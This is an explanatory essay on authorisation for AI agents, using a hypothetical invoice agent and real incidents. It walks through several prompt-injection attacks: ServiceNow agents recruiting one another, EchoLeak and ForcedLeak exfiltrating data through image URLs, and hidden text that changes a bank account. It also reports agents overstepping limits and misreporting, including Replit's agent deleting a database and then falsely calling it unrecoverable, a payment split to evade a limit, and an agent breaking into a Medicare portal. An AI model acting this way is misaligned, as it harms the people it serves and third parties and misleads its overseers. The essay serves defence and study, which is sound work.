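Hardy argues that the compiler's code was correct until Tymshare added the permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to keep the two separate. Tymshare's first fix let a program choose which authority to use for each request, so a request for the billing file made with the customer's authority would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protection.

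Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and no customer would have one for the billing file.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. A supplier may email the company but has no account in the accounting system. The email on 3 March contained a new bank account number, and the agent's credentials allowed it to save the number. The accounting system correctly checked the agent's permission but had no information about the sender.

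Tymshare's first fix is hard to apply to the agent. The compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in different parts of its code, so a programmer could assign an authority to each part. The agent's model reads the developer's instructions and the supplier's PDF together, and nobody can reliably tell which one caused a tool call. A cautious developer could treat the whole run as acting for the supplier and refuse anything the supplier may not do, but then the agent could never schedule a payment, because suppliers may not schedule payments.

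In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate protection against such attacks to information flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input must not influence trusted actions. The invoice agent can't fully meet that condition, since its job is to make payments in response to invoices. But the company can decide which parts of a payment an invoice may influence. It could let the invoice trigger a payment but not determine which account receives it.

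### Three ways to give the agent access

The agent uses the same service account for every email, and that account belongs to the software. This account made the March edit possible, and the log attributes the change to the agent. An employee who asks the agent for confidential prices will also get them, unless the application checks who is asking.

Alternatively, the agent could use the permissions of the person who makes the request. When a clerk opens the email and tells the agent to process it, the agent works in the accounting system with the clerk's permissions. The curious employee now gets a refusal. Hidden text in the email still works if the clerk is allowed to edit bank accounts, and the change is then logged under the name of a clerk who never asked for it. An instruction that fails when a trainee opens the email may also succeed when the finance director does.

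The company could also issue a narrow credential for each task. Before the model reads the PDF, ordinary code matches the email to a purchase order. It then issues a credential, valid for ten minutes, to read that supplier's record and schedule one payment, up to the amount of the order, to the account already on file. The model may still follow the hidden text and request the edit, but the accounting system rejects the request because the credential doesn't cover it. Such a credential is close to Hardy's capability, which Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends for AI agents.

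| Attack | Shared service account | Requesting clerk's permissions | Credential for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text asks for a new bank account | Succeeds | Succeeds if the clerk may edit bank accounts | Fails |
| An employee asks for records they may not see | Succeeds unless the application checks | Fails | Fails if the issuer checks the employee's rights |
| A thief copies the credential | The thief can use all the agent's permissions until someone revokes it | The thief can do what the clerk may do until it expires | The thief can at most schedule one payment to the supplier |
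| A fake invoice asks for too much money | Succeeds up to €10,000 | Succeeds up to the clerk's limit | Succeeds only up to the amount of the order |
| The record already contains a fraudster's account | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The narrow credential is the best of the three for this agent, but how well it protects depends on where its terms come from. If the code copied the payment limit from the invoice, the fraudster would be setting the limit. Some bills, such as those for electricity, have no purchase order to take the terms from, so a clerk would have to set them.

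### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the company again splits the job between a reading agent and a paying agent. If both use the shared account, the reading agent can still make payments even though it no longer needs to. Hidden text in a PDF can therefore do as much damage as before the split.

If the agents use the clerk's permissions, the reading agent passes the clerk's token to the paying agent. Both agents then have all the clerk's permissions, and a thief can steal the token from either one. The accounting system receives only the clerk's name, whichever agent makes the call.

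With task credentials, the program that coordinates the agents can hold the permission for the whole task and give each agent a part of it. The reading agent may read one email and one supplier record, while the paying agent may schedule one payment. A useful rule is that handing over work may reduce the rights that come with it but never increase them. The coordinating program must not automatically grant whatever permissions the reading agent requests, because hidden text may have prompted the request.

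A valid credential, like a valid signature, doesn't show that the reading agent extracted the right amount. If hidden text made the agent report too high an amount, the limit from the purchase order would block that amount only if it exceeded the order.

### ServiceNow: recruited agents and borrowed identities

ServiceNow makes software that companies use for help-desk requests and other internal work, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni showed how one of these agents could draw another into an attack. According to The Hacker News (2025), default settings put agents in the same team and let them find one another. An agent with a harmless job could read text that an attacker had placed in a record, then recruit a more powerful agent to change records, copy data or send emails. The attack worked even with ServiceNow's prompt injection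 protection switched on.

By default, the agents run with the permissions of the person who started the interaction. If an administrator starts an agent, malicious text could take effect with the administrator's permissions, even if whoever wrote it has few. This confused deputy problem shows the weakness of using the requester's permissions.

ServiceNow responded that the system worked as intended and updated its documentation to describe the risks more clearly. AppOmni advises customers to supervise agents' actions and keep the agents' duties separate. AppOmni's findings describe possible attacks, and The Hacker News reports no victims.

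A separate flaw, CVE-2025-12420, affected the Now Assist AI Agents application and the Virtual Agent API, which connects outside chat programs to ServiceNow. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025. An attacker without an account could impersonate a user whose email address they knew and run AI agents with that user's permissions. By impersonating an administrator, the attacker could create a new account with full privileges.

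The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of its hosted systems on 30 October and gave the fix to partners and self-hosting customers. The CVE record followed on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix.

AppOmni considers the impersonation alone a fairly small risk. It became serious because ServiceNow had supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table. ServiceNow removed that agent after the report. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* lists the weakness given by ServiceNow as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the agent's part in the problem better than the impersonation. The impersonated user did have the permissions, but the system had accepted the wrong person as that user. A task credential might not have helped either, because an issuer that accepts a false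 identity will issue credentials to an attacker.

### The stolen Drift tokens

Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to find sales leads. These companies connect Drift to systems such as Salesforce, where many businesses keep customer records, so that it can pass the leads on. Drift held OAuth tokens that let it use the companies' accounts on those systems without their passwords.

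According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, found that the intruder used them from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from Salesforce. The data included support cases, customer accounts, user details and sales opportunities, and the intruder searched it for passwords and access keys. On 9 August the intruder also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift.

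Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, The Hacker News reported. According to Krebs on Security (2025), the theft went beyond the data known to have been taken, because the stolen tokens included ones for Slack, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI services.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Krebs on Security points out that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift and Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought it back on 16 September. It says it has since replaced credentials, improved its logs and cut privileges to the minimum each function needs. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account.

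The thief called Salesforce directly, using permissions that Drift's customers had granted to Drift. This was not a confused deputy attack, because nobody had to fool the chatbot, and a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented it. Larsen and colleagues say the problem did not come from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform.

Narrower permissions would have limited what the thief could do with Drift's stolen tokens. A token that could only create sales leads couldn't have exported support cases, although Drift may have needed more access for some of its features. Short-lived tokens might have helped less, because the thief also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new ones. In a June 2025 column quoted by Krebs on Security, Joshua Wright of the security company Counter Hack wrote that attackers who stay within a user's existing access often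 escape notice. He calls the underlying problem "authorization sprawl".

### What the entries don't record

The identity and privilege abuse entry in OWASP's list for agents fits all three events. The table also includes entries from OWASP's LLM list, chosen by their definitions.

| Event | Whose permissions | Other entries that fit | Question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow agents recruit one another | The employee who started the first agent | Prompt injection; excessive agency | Did the employee's request cover the second agent's actions? |
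| CVE-2025-12420 in ServiceNow | The impersonated user | Excessive agency | Who approved an agent that could create records in any table? |
| Theft of Drift tokens | Each customer that connected Drift | Supply chain; sensitive information disclosure | What did Drift need the access for, and until when? |

The entries describe the abuse but give no way to record who authorised an action, for what purpose and for how long. For the invoice agent, such a record could state that a named clerk approved paying one invoice to one supplier, up to the amount of the order, and that the approval expired at 10:15 on 3 March. An accounting system that checked each request against this record would have refused to change the bank account, and an investigator could have seen at once that no one had approved the change.

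An OAuth token usually has a scope (the kinds of access it allows) and often an expiry time, but neither shows why someone granted the access. A company that reads about "privilege abuse" and only reduces its agent's permissions will still lack this information. A list of ten risks can't fairly be expected to define a data format for recording it.

Poorly chosen permissions also tend to stay out of public records. The impersonation flaw got a CVE because ServiceNow could fix it in its product. The settings that let agents recruit one another apparently didn't get one, since ServiceNow regards them as intended behaviour. The invoice company's own settings wouldn't get one either.

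The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has the same limit. Constantin explains that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Penalties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. If attackers exploited a bug in the accounting software, its manufacturer would have to report it. In the March fraud, every product worked as the company had configured it, so these rules require no report from anyone. Other laws, such as those on personal data, might apply in some cases.

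There are reasons to keep single deployments out of a vulnerability catalogue. Customers use a CVE to find out which product to update, but the invoice company's settings affect only that company, and publishing them would mostly help attackers. But if hundreds of companies make the same mistake, the pattern matters to everyone who uses such agents, and neither system is designed to reveal it.

### The Agent Control Standard

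On 2 September 2026, OWASP announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, an open-source specification. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity co-created the standard. His colleague Rock Lambros, who co-led the 2026 LLM list, is one of the contributors coordinating it. Its founders say no single company controls it.

The Agent Control Standard specifies hooks, points where the agent's software pauses so that a separate program can check the next action. According to the standard's May 2026 launch announcement, hooks run, for example, when an agent receives input, calls a tool, stores a memory, executes code or calls another agent. The checking program can allow, deny or modify the action. Pillar Security, a contributor to the standard, says the program receives the tool's name and arguments, the identity and the earlier turns, and can also ask a question or defer a decision.

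In March, a hook before the editing tool could have denied the change with a simple rule that no run started by an outside email may change a bank account. The invoice company would have had to write that rule itself, because the standard defines only where a check runs and what form its answer takes. A fixed rule is unaffected by persuasive text, whereas another language model that checks by reading the conversation might be misled by the same hidden instruction.

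Microsoft, which has a separate specification with a similar name, explains why such checks need the agent's history. A token for the messaging service Slack may be safe to use for posting a meeting summary but dangerous to use once the agent has read a confidential document. Ordinary access control checks only whether the token may be used for Slack.

The Agent Control Standard also extends two existing log formats, OpenTelemetry and OCSF, and formats for listing software components. One aim, according to the project's description of its code, is to trace every action to the task that started it, even through several agents. That would help show who authorised an action. But the invoice agent's task starts with a stranger's email, so even a perfect trace would lead back to the fraudster. The company would still need a record of who had the right to approve the payment.

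The standard's work on identity was unfinished at the launch in May. Contributors were still defining how companies should authenticate agents, issue short-lived credentials and grant access only when an agent needs it. Those parts would cover how long a permission lasts.

### NIST's work on agent identity

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project on the same questions. The document is a draft concept paper, so it sets no requirements. NIST (2026) says the project would apply existing identity standards and good practice to agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the planned result is a practical guide based on a demonstration with commercial products.

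Public responses indicate the paper's scope. In *Re*, astral100 (2026) says the paper focuses on OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (a standard for logging in through another service) and SPIFFE/SPIRE (which gives programs their own identities). Project Navi responds to its sections on authorisation, prompt injection, and auditing and non-repudiation (keeping evidence so that nobody can later deny an action). For agents that write software, Project Navi proposes "capability leases", with a broker between the untrusted agent and the program that holds the privileges. Judging by the name, a capability lease is Hardy's capability with a time limit.

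NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November 2026 about the project's next steps. It has published a summary of the comments and plans to release more material as it is ready. In a post based on the comments, NIST says many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. Companies can therefore start with familiar measures, such as separate accounts and expiry dates, before the guide is finished.

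## What if every step is permitted and the result is still harmful?

Even a credential that records who approved an action, and for what purpose, covers one action at a time. Suppose the invoice company lets its agent read the mailbox, look up supplier records and reply to suppliers' questions. A reviewer who considered these permissions separately would probably approve all three. Together, they let a stranger obtain a supplier's prices by emailing the agent, which looks them up and sends them in its reply.

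A list of single risks is poorly suited to finding such cases. The tool misuse entry on OWASP's list for agents covers harmful sequences of permitted calls, but a team still has to work out which sequences those are. An agent's 14 permissions can be combined into 91 pairs and 364 groups of three. *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, argues that the most damaging scenarios often involve an agent doing something it was technically allowed to do. The piece gives no figures, but researchers found two such flaws in widely used products in 2025.

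### EchoLeak: data in the address of an image

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal websites and Teams chats. In January 2025, Aim Security's research lab told Microsoft that an outsider could extract this data by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711.

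The email's instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned an AI, so Microsoft's prompt injection filter let the email through. The email also covered many everyday topics, such as staff leave, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it when the employee asked an ordinary question. Copilot then had the stranger's text and the company's data in the same context window. It followed the instructions and put sensitive data into the URL of an image in its answer.

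The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but a Teams service on one of those domains would fetch content from other addresses on request. The data went from the employee's files into Copilot's answer, then to a Microsoft server, and then to the attacker's server.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. Someone reviewing its tools would have found no obvious way for data to leave, because the way out was a side effect of displaying pictures.

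The injection filter failed to flag the email, and a second filter, which removed outside links from answers, failed to catch one way of writing them. But Copilot read only what the employee was allowed to read, and the browser contacted only an approved domain, so an access check at either point would have allowed the action.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in use. But Microsoft said that no attacker had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

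### ForcedLeak: an approved domain for $5

Salesforce Agentforce is a platform for building agents that work with customer records. Companies that use Salesforce can put a form on their website that saves visitors' details as sales leads. On 28 July 2025, the security company Noma reported that an attacker could use this form to steal customer data, a flaw it called ForcedLeak, according to The Hacker News (2025).

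The form's description field accepts 42,000 characters, which is plenty of room for an attacker's instructions, according to Noma's report, reposted as *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025). The instructions have no effect until an employee asks the agent to look at the lead and answer its questions. The agent then follows them as well as the employee's instructions. In Noma's demonstration, it looked up other leads' email addresses and put them into an image URL.

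The image came from a domain on Salesforce's approved list. The domain's registration had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma's report describes a demonstration and names no victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* lists contact details, sales plans and internal communications among the data at risk.

Salesforce took back the domain. From 8 September, it also blocked its agents from linking to any address an administrator hadn't approved. This is a strong barrier, but it depends on the quality of the approved list, which was the weak point in ForcedLeak. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* notes that an address on the list is approved for the whole organisation, not only for agents. If a marketing employee gets a survey site approved, agents can link to it too.

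The table shows the permission that each attack used at each stage.

| Stage | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text enters | Anyone may email an employee | Any visitor may fill in the sales form |
| The model reads it | Copilot may search the employee's mailbox | The agent may read a lead that an employee asks about |
| The model reads private data | Copilot may read the employee's files and chats | The agent may look up other leads |
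| Data enters the answer | Answers may contain images | Answers may contain images |
| Data leaves | The browser may load images from Teams, and Teams may fetch outside addresses | The browser may load images from a domain that Salesforce trusts |

### How many entries does each case cover?

Published classifications of EchoLeak range from one entry to five. Reddy and Gujral matched its steps to five entries in the 2023 OWASP list: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. They included overreliance because the attacker instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee couldn't tell that an outsider had influenced the answer.

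Ravia names three entries by code, LLM01, LLM02 and LLM04, without giving the edition. The 2025 meanings fit best, which would make them prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, and data and model poisoning. Sotiropoulos and colleagues use EchoLeak as an example of only one entry, agent goal hijack, in their launch post for OWASP's agent list.

ForcedLeak fits at least four entries on the 2025 LLM list, which was current when Noma found the flaw. The form carried a prompt injection, and the agent disclosed sensitive information. It did so through an image address that nobody checked properly, which is improper output handling. The agent also had excessive agency, because a request about one lead gave it access to the others.

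A company could work through all of these entries and still miss that the problem lay in how they connected. Ravia proposes calling this connection an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to the stack overflow, a kind of memory error that programmers could build a specific defence against once it had a name. His company sells protection against scope violations, so it benefits if the term catches on. The comparison is still reasonable, because a developer can't learn from the term "prompt injection" alone that strangers' emails should be kept apart from internal files.

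### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules from 2025 classify combinations of capabilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once, because an attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out the data. He cites Microsoft 365 Copilot as a recent case and, in *ForcedLeak* (2025), calls the Salesforce flaw a classic example.

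Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. It limits an agent to at most two of three properties in one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Content that an attacker could control | Untrustworthy inputs | Emails and PDFs from anyone |
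| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems | Supplier records, contracts and prices |
| Effect | Communication that could carry data out | External communication or any change of state | Edits records and schedules payments; data could leave through an image in its daily summary |

Under Willison's rule, the invoice company should block images and links in the agent's summary. The agent would then have no obvious way to send data out, so the trifecta would be incomplete. But the fraud of 3 March would still work, because the fraudster could get the money without any data leaving. Willison defined the trifecta around data theft, so a company that uses it as a complete test will miss changed records and false payments.

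Meta's rule does catch the March fraud because editing a record is a change of state, so the company has to give up one of the properties. It could accept invoices only from trusted senders, but a criminal may have broken into a supplier's mailbox. The company can't remove the agent's access to the accounting system without making the agent useless.

The remaining option is to limit the agent's power to act. Meta would let an email agent send messages without approval if they went only to trusted recipients. By analogy, the invoice agent could pay accounts that a clerk had already confirmed, and ask a clerk about anything else.

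Both rules limit what agents can do, including when they handle invoices. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, lists invoices as private data and supplier documents as untrusted input, and thinks people don't fully appreciate how much the trifecta restricts agents. This objection doesn't dispute the rules' accuracy. A company may decide that the convenience is worth the risk, but the rules don't help it compare the two because they don't measure how large the harm could be.

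It is also hard to tell whether an agent has a way to send data out. Willison himself calls the possible routes "almost limitless" and gives loading an image and offering a link to click as examples. Before January 2025, Microsoft's developers could have believed in good faith that Copilot had no such route.

The Rule of Two also seems to permit agents that can cause harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram as labelling every overlap of two properties "Safe". Suppose the company has another agent that reads public web forms and books delivery slots at the warehouse, with no access to private data. An outsider could fill every slot with false bookings. Meta could reply that the booking system is sensitive. But if every system worth disrupting counts as sensitive, any agent that can change one already has two of the properties.

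Meta is more cautious in its text than in its diagram. It says that an agent can follow the rule and still make mistakes, have excessive privileges or give misleading answers, and that the rule supplements least privilege.

Counting properties by session can also hide a risk. After 3 March, the supplier's record contains the fraudster's account number. If a clerk later starts a payment run with no outside email in the context window, the agent seems to have only two properties, yet it pays the fraudster. Meta's example of a coding agent suggests filtering data by who wrote it. For the invoice agent, the accounting system would have to record that the account number came from an outside email.

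### Forty payments under the limit

Neither rule covers how often an agent uses a permission. Suppose the fraudster's account is on a supplier's record, and the fraudster emails 40 invoices for €9,800 each, all with different invoice numbers. The accounting system checks that the supplier exists, that the account matches the record and that the amount is below €10,000. All 40 payments pass, and they total €392,000.

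This is an abuse of business rules, the use of permitted functions in a way that defeats the rules' purpose. The company set the €10,000 limit so that a person would review large losses, but the limit applies only to single payments. Dishonest employees and suppliers also split invoices to stay under such limits, without AI. An agent makes this easier, because a clerk would probably wonder about the fifth identical amount.

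OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a related example in which an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The guide's table of failures to test for includes approved capabilities that "combine into an unintended business effect".

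The guide also recommends estimating an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another person or system must make an independent decision. For the invoice agent, that is at least €392,000 after 40 payments, rather than the €10,000 suggested by the payment limit, and the total keeps growing until another check intervenes.

### Controls that accounting already has

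Accountants have long dealt with false invoices and altered bank details, and several of their usual controls would work here. Separation of duties means that nobody controls every step of a transaction. A cumulative limit caps the total of many payments. A call-back is a phone call to the supplier to confirm new bank details. Many companies also match each invoice to an order and a delivery record. The table compares these controls in two versions of the 40-payment fraud.

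| Control | A fraudster's account is on the supplier's record | A real supplier bills for goods it never delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties: only a clerk can change bank details | Prevents the fraud if the clerk checks the change | No effect, unless someone else also confirms deliveries |
| Cumulative limit of €30,000 per supplier per week | Stops the fourth payment, so the first week's loss is €29,400 | The same |
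| Call-back before the first payment to a new account | Prevents the fraud | No effect, because the supplier's bank details are genuine |
| Match with an order and a delivery record | Stops invoices that have no matching order and delivery | Stops them if the warehouse records deliveries accurately |

Separation of duties works with human staff largely because two people would have to conspire. Two agents that read the same email with the same model don't offer that protection, so at least one of the duties should belong to a person or to ordinary code that doesn't read the email.

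Cumulative limits are easy to automate, but a fraudster can get round one that applies to each supplier separately. With 40 altered supplier records and one payment to each, no supplier would reach its weekly limit, so the company also needs a limit on total payments. A cap of €60,000 a day allows six payments of €9,800, so 40 payments would take seven working days, which gives someone time to notice. However, the cap will also delay genuine invoices on a busy day.

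No entry on either OWASP list and none of the 16 ATLAS tactics is about cumulative payment limits or call-backs. The closest are OWASP's remedies for excessive agency, which include human approval for high-impact actions and limits on the number of actions. But a limit on the number of payments is not a limit on their total value. OpenAI's guide describes this failure but groups it with tool misuse and excessive agency.

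Such measures fit more naturally in a general catalogue of security controls, such as NIST's SP 800-53, which includes separation of duties as AC-5. Reddy and Gujral used the same catalogue for EchoLeak but chose AC-6, least privilege. A threat list can't reasonably include every company's payment rules, but it could include advice to ask the finance department which ones exist. A security team working only from OWASP's headings might never ask.

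### What can a person catch?

OWASP's advice and Meta's rule both include human approval as a remedy, and vendors have adopted it. In August 2025, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisories* that Agentforce's standard actions would require confirmation, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. These actions include changing a customer's contact details, cancelling an order, resetting a password and adding a comment to a case. Salesforce warned users that agents would ask for confirmation more often.

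Approval only helps if the harmful step triggers an approval request. In EchoLeak, the employee asked a question and the data leaked when the answer appeared, with no action to approve. Salesforce's confirmations would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, since the data leaked through an image. OpenAI adds that when someone approves an outgoing message, the agent has already read the sensitive records, which could still leak by another permitted route.

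Reddy and Gujral rate human review of external content as effective against nearly every step of an attack like EchoLeak, but their comparison is theoretical because they ran no experiments. A reviewer would also have had to recognise the attack in an email that Microsoft's filter had missed.

The person approving a request may not learn what the approval covers. Nguyen and colleagues, who compiled the list of 193 threats, give the example of a request to "schedule follow-up emails" that conceals five tool calls, one of which queries 50,000 customer records. The problem grows when several agents share the work. One agent's screen may show three tools and another's four, but no screen shows the whole sequence of 11.

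Nguyen and colleagues also describe reviewers who get so many similar-looking requests that they click "Approve All". An attacker can wait for a busy period and add a dangerous request to the pile. Evoke Security (2025) objects to the Rule of Two for a similar reason, arguing that approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that users may confirm a warning blindly and that approval is poorly suited to background processes. The second limitation applies to the invoice agent, which runs in the background.

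Little measured evidence exists on this point. Nguyen and colleagues derived their examples from AI-assisted threat modelling. Evoke Security, which sells security services, offers no figures in its objection, and Microsoft's red team published no counts for its attacks on human review. None of them reports how often reviewers approve a harmful request, so a company can't assume its own clerks will catch any particular share of such requests.

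The chance of catching the fraud depends on why the clerk is inattentive, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a hurried clerk has a 5% chance of noticing that any one of the 40 invoices is false, and stops all further payments after noticing one. If the chances are independent, the probability that the clerk catches the fraud is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. On average, about 17 payments worth some €162,000 in total will have gone out by then. But a clerk who approves by habit, and accepts the first invoice because it looks normal, will probably accept the other 39 for the same reason, so the chances are not independent.

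Asking the clerk about each payment separately also has the same weakness as the €10,000 limit, because the total never appears on the screen. The accounting system could instead group the day's requests by supplier and by receiving bank account, and show the usual monthly amount beside each total. A clerk who has stopped reading individual invoices may still notice a request to pay €392,000 to a supplier that normally bills €12,000 a month.

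## What if there is no attacker?

The 40 false payments needed a fraudster to write the invoices, but an agent can also pay the wrong people when everyone involved is honest. Threat lists cover such mistakes less well because they come from computer security, where somebody is usually trying to break in. MITRE and NIST define their entries around an attacker, while several of OWASP's definitions allow for accidents.

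### Error, misread instruction and exceeded scope

Even without an attacker, an agent can get a fact wrong, misunderstand a request, or take unauthorized steps to complete its task.

| What goes wrong | Example in the invoice agent | OWASP entries that touch it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | It misreads a supplier number and pays another company | Misinformation; excessive agency |
| Misread instruction | A clerk writes "clear the old invoices", meaning archive them, and the agent pays them | Excessive agency |
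| Exceeded scope | It may not pay a €14,000 invoice, so it makes two payments of €7,000 | Rogue agents; excessive agency |

On a bank statement, two payments of €7,000 look the same whether the agent got round the limit, paid one invoice twice by mistake or misunderstood a request to pay in instalments. The company can tell these cases apart only if it has kept the agent's input and a record of its steps.

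Excessive agency is relevant to all three because it applies regardless of what caused the bad output. But an agent that pays invoices must have permission to pay suppliers, and a payment to the wrong supplier uses the same permission. Neither OWASP list has an entry for the misunderstanding itself.

The "cascading failures" entry on OWASP's list for agents can apply to any of the three once other agents or systems act on the result. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) describes a misconfigured agent that gets stuck in a loop and overwhelms the services it shares with other software.

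### A misread supplier number

Two of the invoice company's suppliers have similar names, Brandt Transport (number 4821) and Brandt Transport Nord (4827). Brandt Transport sends a poor scan of an invoice for €6,200. The agent reads the number as 4827, treats the difference in the name as an abbreviation, and schedules the payment. The payment passes all the accounting system's checks, so the money goes to the wrong company.

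At the end of the month, two discrepancies should reveal the mistake. Brandt Transport has delivered an order but has no invoice on file, and Brandt Transport Nord has an invoice but no order. Suppose the company also lets the agent reconcile the accounts, which means finding and explaining such differences. The agent concludes that a clerk assigned the order to the wrong supplier and moves it to Brandt Transport Nord (4827), which removes both discrepancies. When Brandt Transport sends a reminder, the agent finds a matching order marked as paid and files the reminder.

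This sequence can happen without the agent concealing anything. The reconciliation entry is a plausible explanation of records that the agent's earlier mistake had made wrong. OWASP's misinformation entry, which ranked near the top in the incident data, covers both the misread number and the false explanation.

Security monitoring would probably miss the payment too, because the agent gains no extra privileges. Cross reports that Obsidian Security found traditional tools often overlook even agents that do gain them, because the credentials are valid throughout.

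A simple control would have caught the original error. The company could add two check digits to each supplier number, equal to the remainder when the number is divided by 97. Brandt Transport's number, 4821, becomes 4821-68, because 4821 = 49 × 97 + 68. If the agent reads 4827-68, ordinary code calculates a remainder of 74 and rejects the number. A fraudster could easily get past this check by working out the right digits, but it works against errors because a misread number is unlikely to match its check digits.

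### What the company can undo

Some of the agent's actions are easy to reverse if the company notices them, while others depend on people outside it.

| Action | Can the company reverse it? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| The false reconciliation entry | Yes, with a correcting entry | A record of what the agent changed and why |
| An edit to a supplier's record | Yes | A stored copy of the earlier version |
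| A payment scheduled for Friday | Yes, before the bank carries it out | Someone who notices in time |
| A payment that has reached another account | Not by itself | Help from the recipient or the banks |
| An email that reveals a supplier's prices | No | The company can only ask the reader to delete it |

Brandt Transport Nord will probably return the €6,200 when someone asks, whereas a fraudster would have moved the money on. Whether a wrong payment results from a mistake or fraud, holding each payment for two days gives a clerk time to cancel it, and costs the company almost nothing if invoices are due in 30 days.

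The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government intelligence and cyber security agency, gives similar advice without limiting it to attacks. In July 2026, ASD (2026) recommended logging what agents do and being able to interrupt them, review their actions and reverse those actions where necessary. Payments and emails are hard to reverse, so the company has to check them before the agent sends them.

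### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his production database during a freeze, despite explicit instructions not to change anything. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generated it afterwards in answer to a question.

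The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had been wrong "and the rollback did work".

The summary in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) nevertheless describes the data loss as permanent. Lemkin's own account is better evidence. If an owner had believed the agent, they might have given up on data that was still recoverable. A company should therefore write down what it can restore, and how, before an agent can advise on it.

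Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't touch the code. He also promised an investigation into what happened, NDTV reports. It's unclear from the published accounts whether the agent misread the freeze or ignored it. OWASP's contributors use the case to illustrate rogue agents, but Replit's main remedy, keeping the agent away from the production database, addresses excessive agency and works in both cases.

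OWASP's round-up of early 2026 includes a similar loss, in which the OpenClaw agent deleted a user's inbox. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes a case closer to ordinary business. To do what its user had asked, an agent removed another customer from a waiting list, a step the user hadn't explicitly approved. ASD calls this specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically meets an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The agent couldn't reverse the removal, and the customer it harmed had no say in how the agent was configured.

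### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. It was supposed to find public statistics, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. After trying and failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, the agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the break-in to the early morning of 19 June, Australian time.

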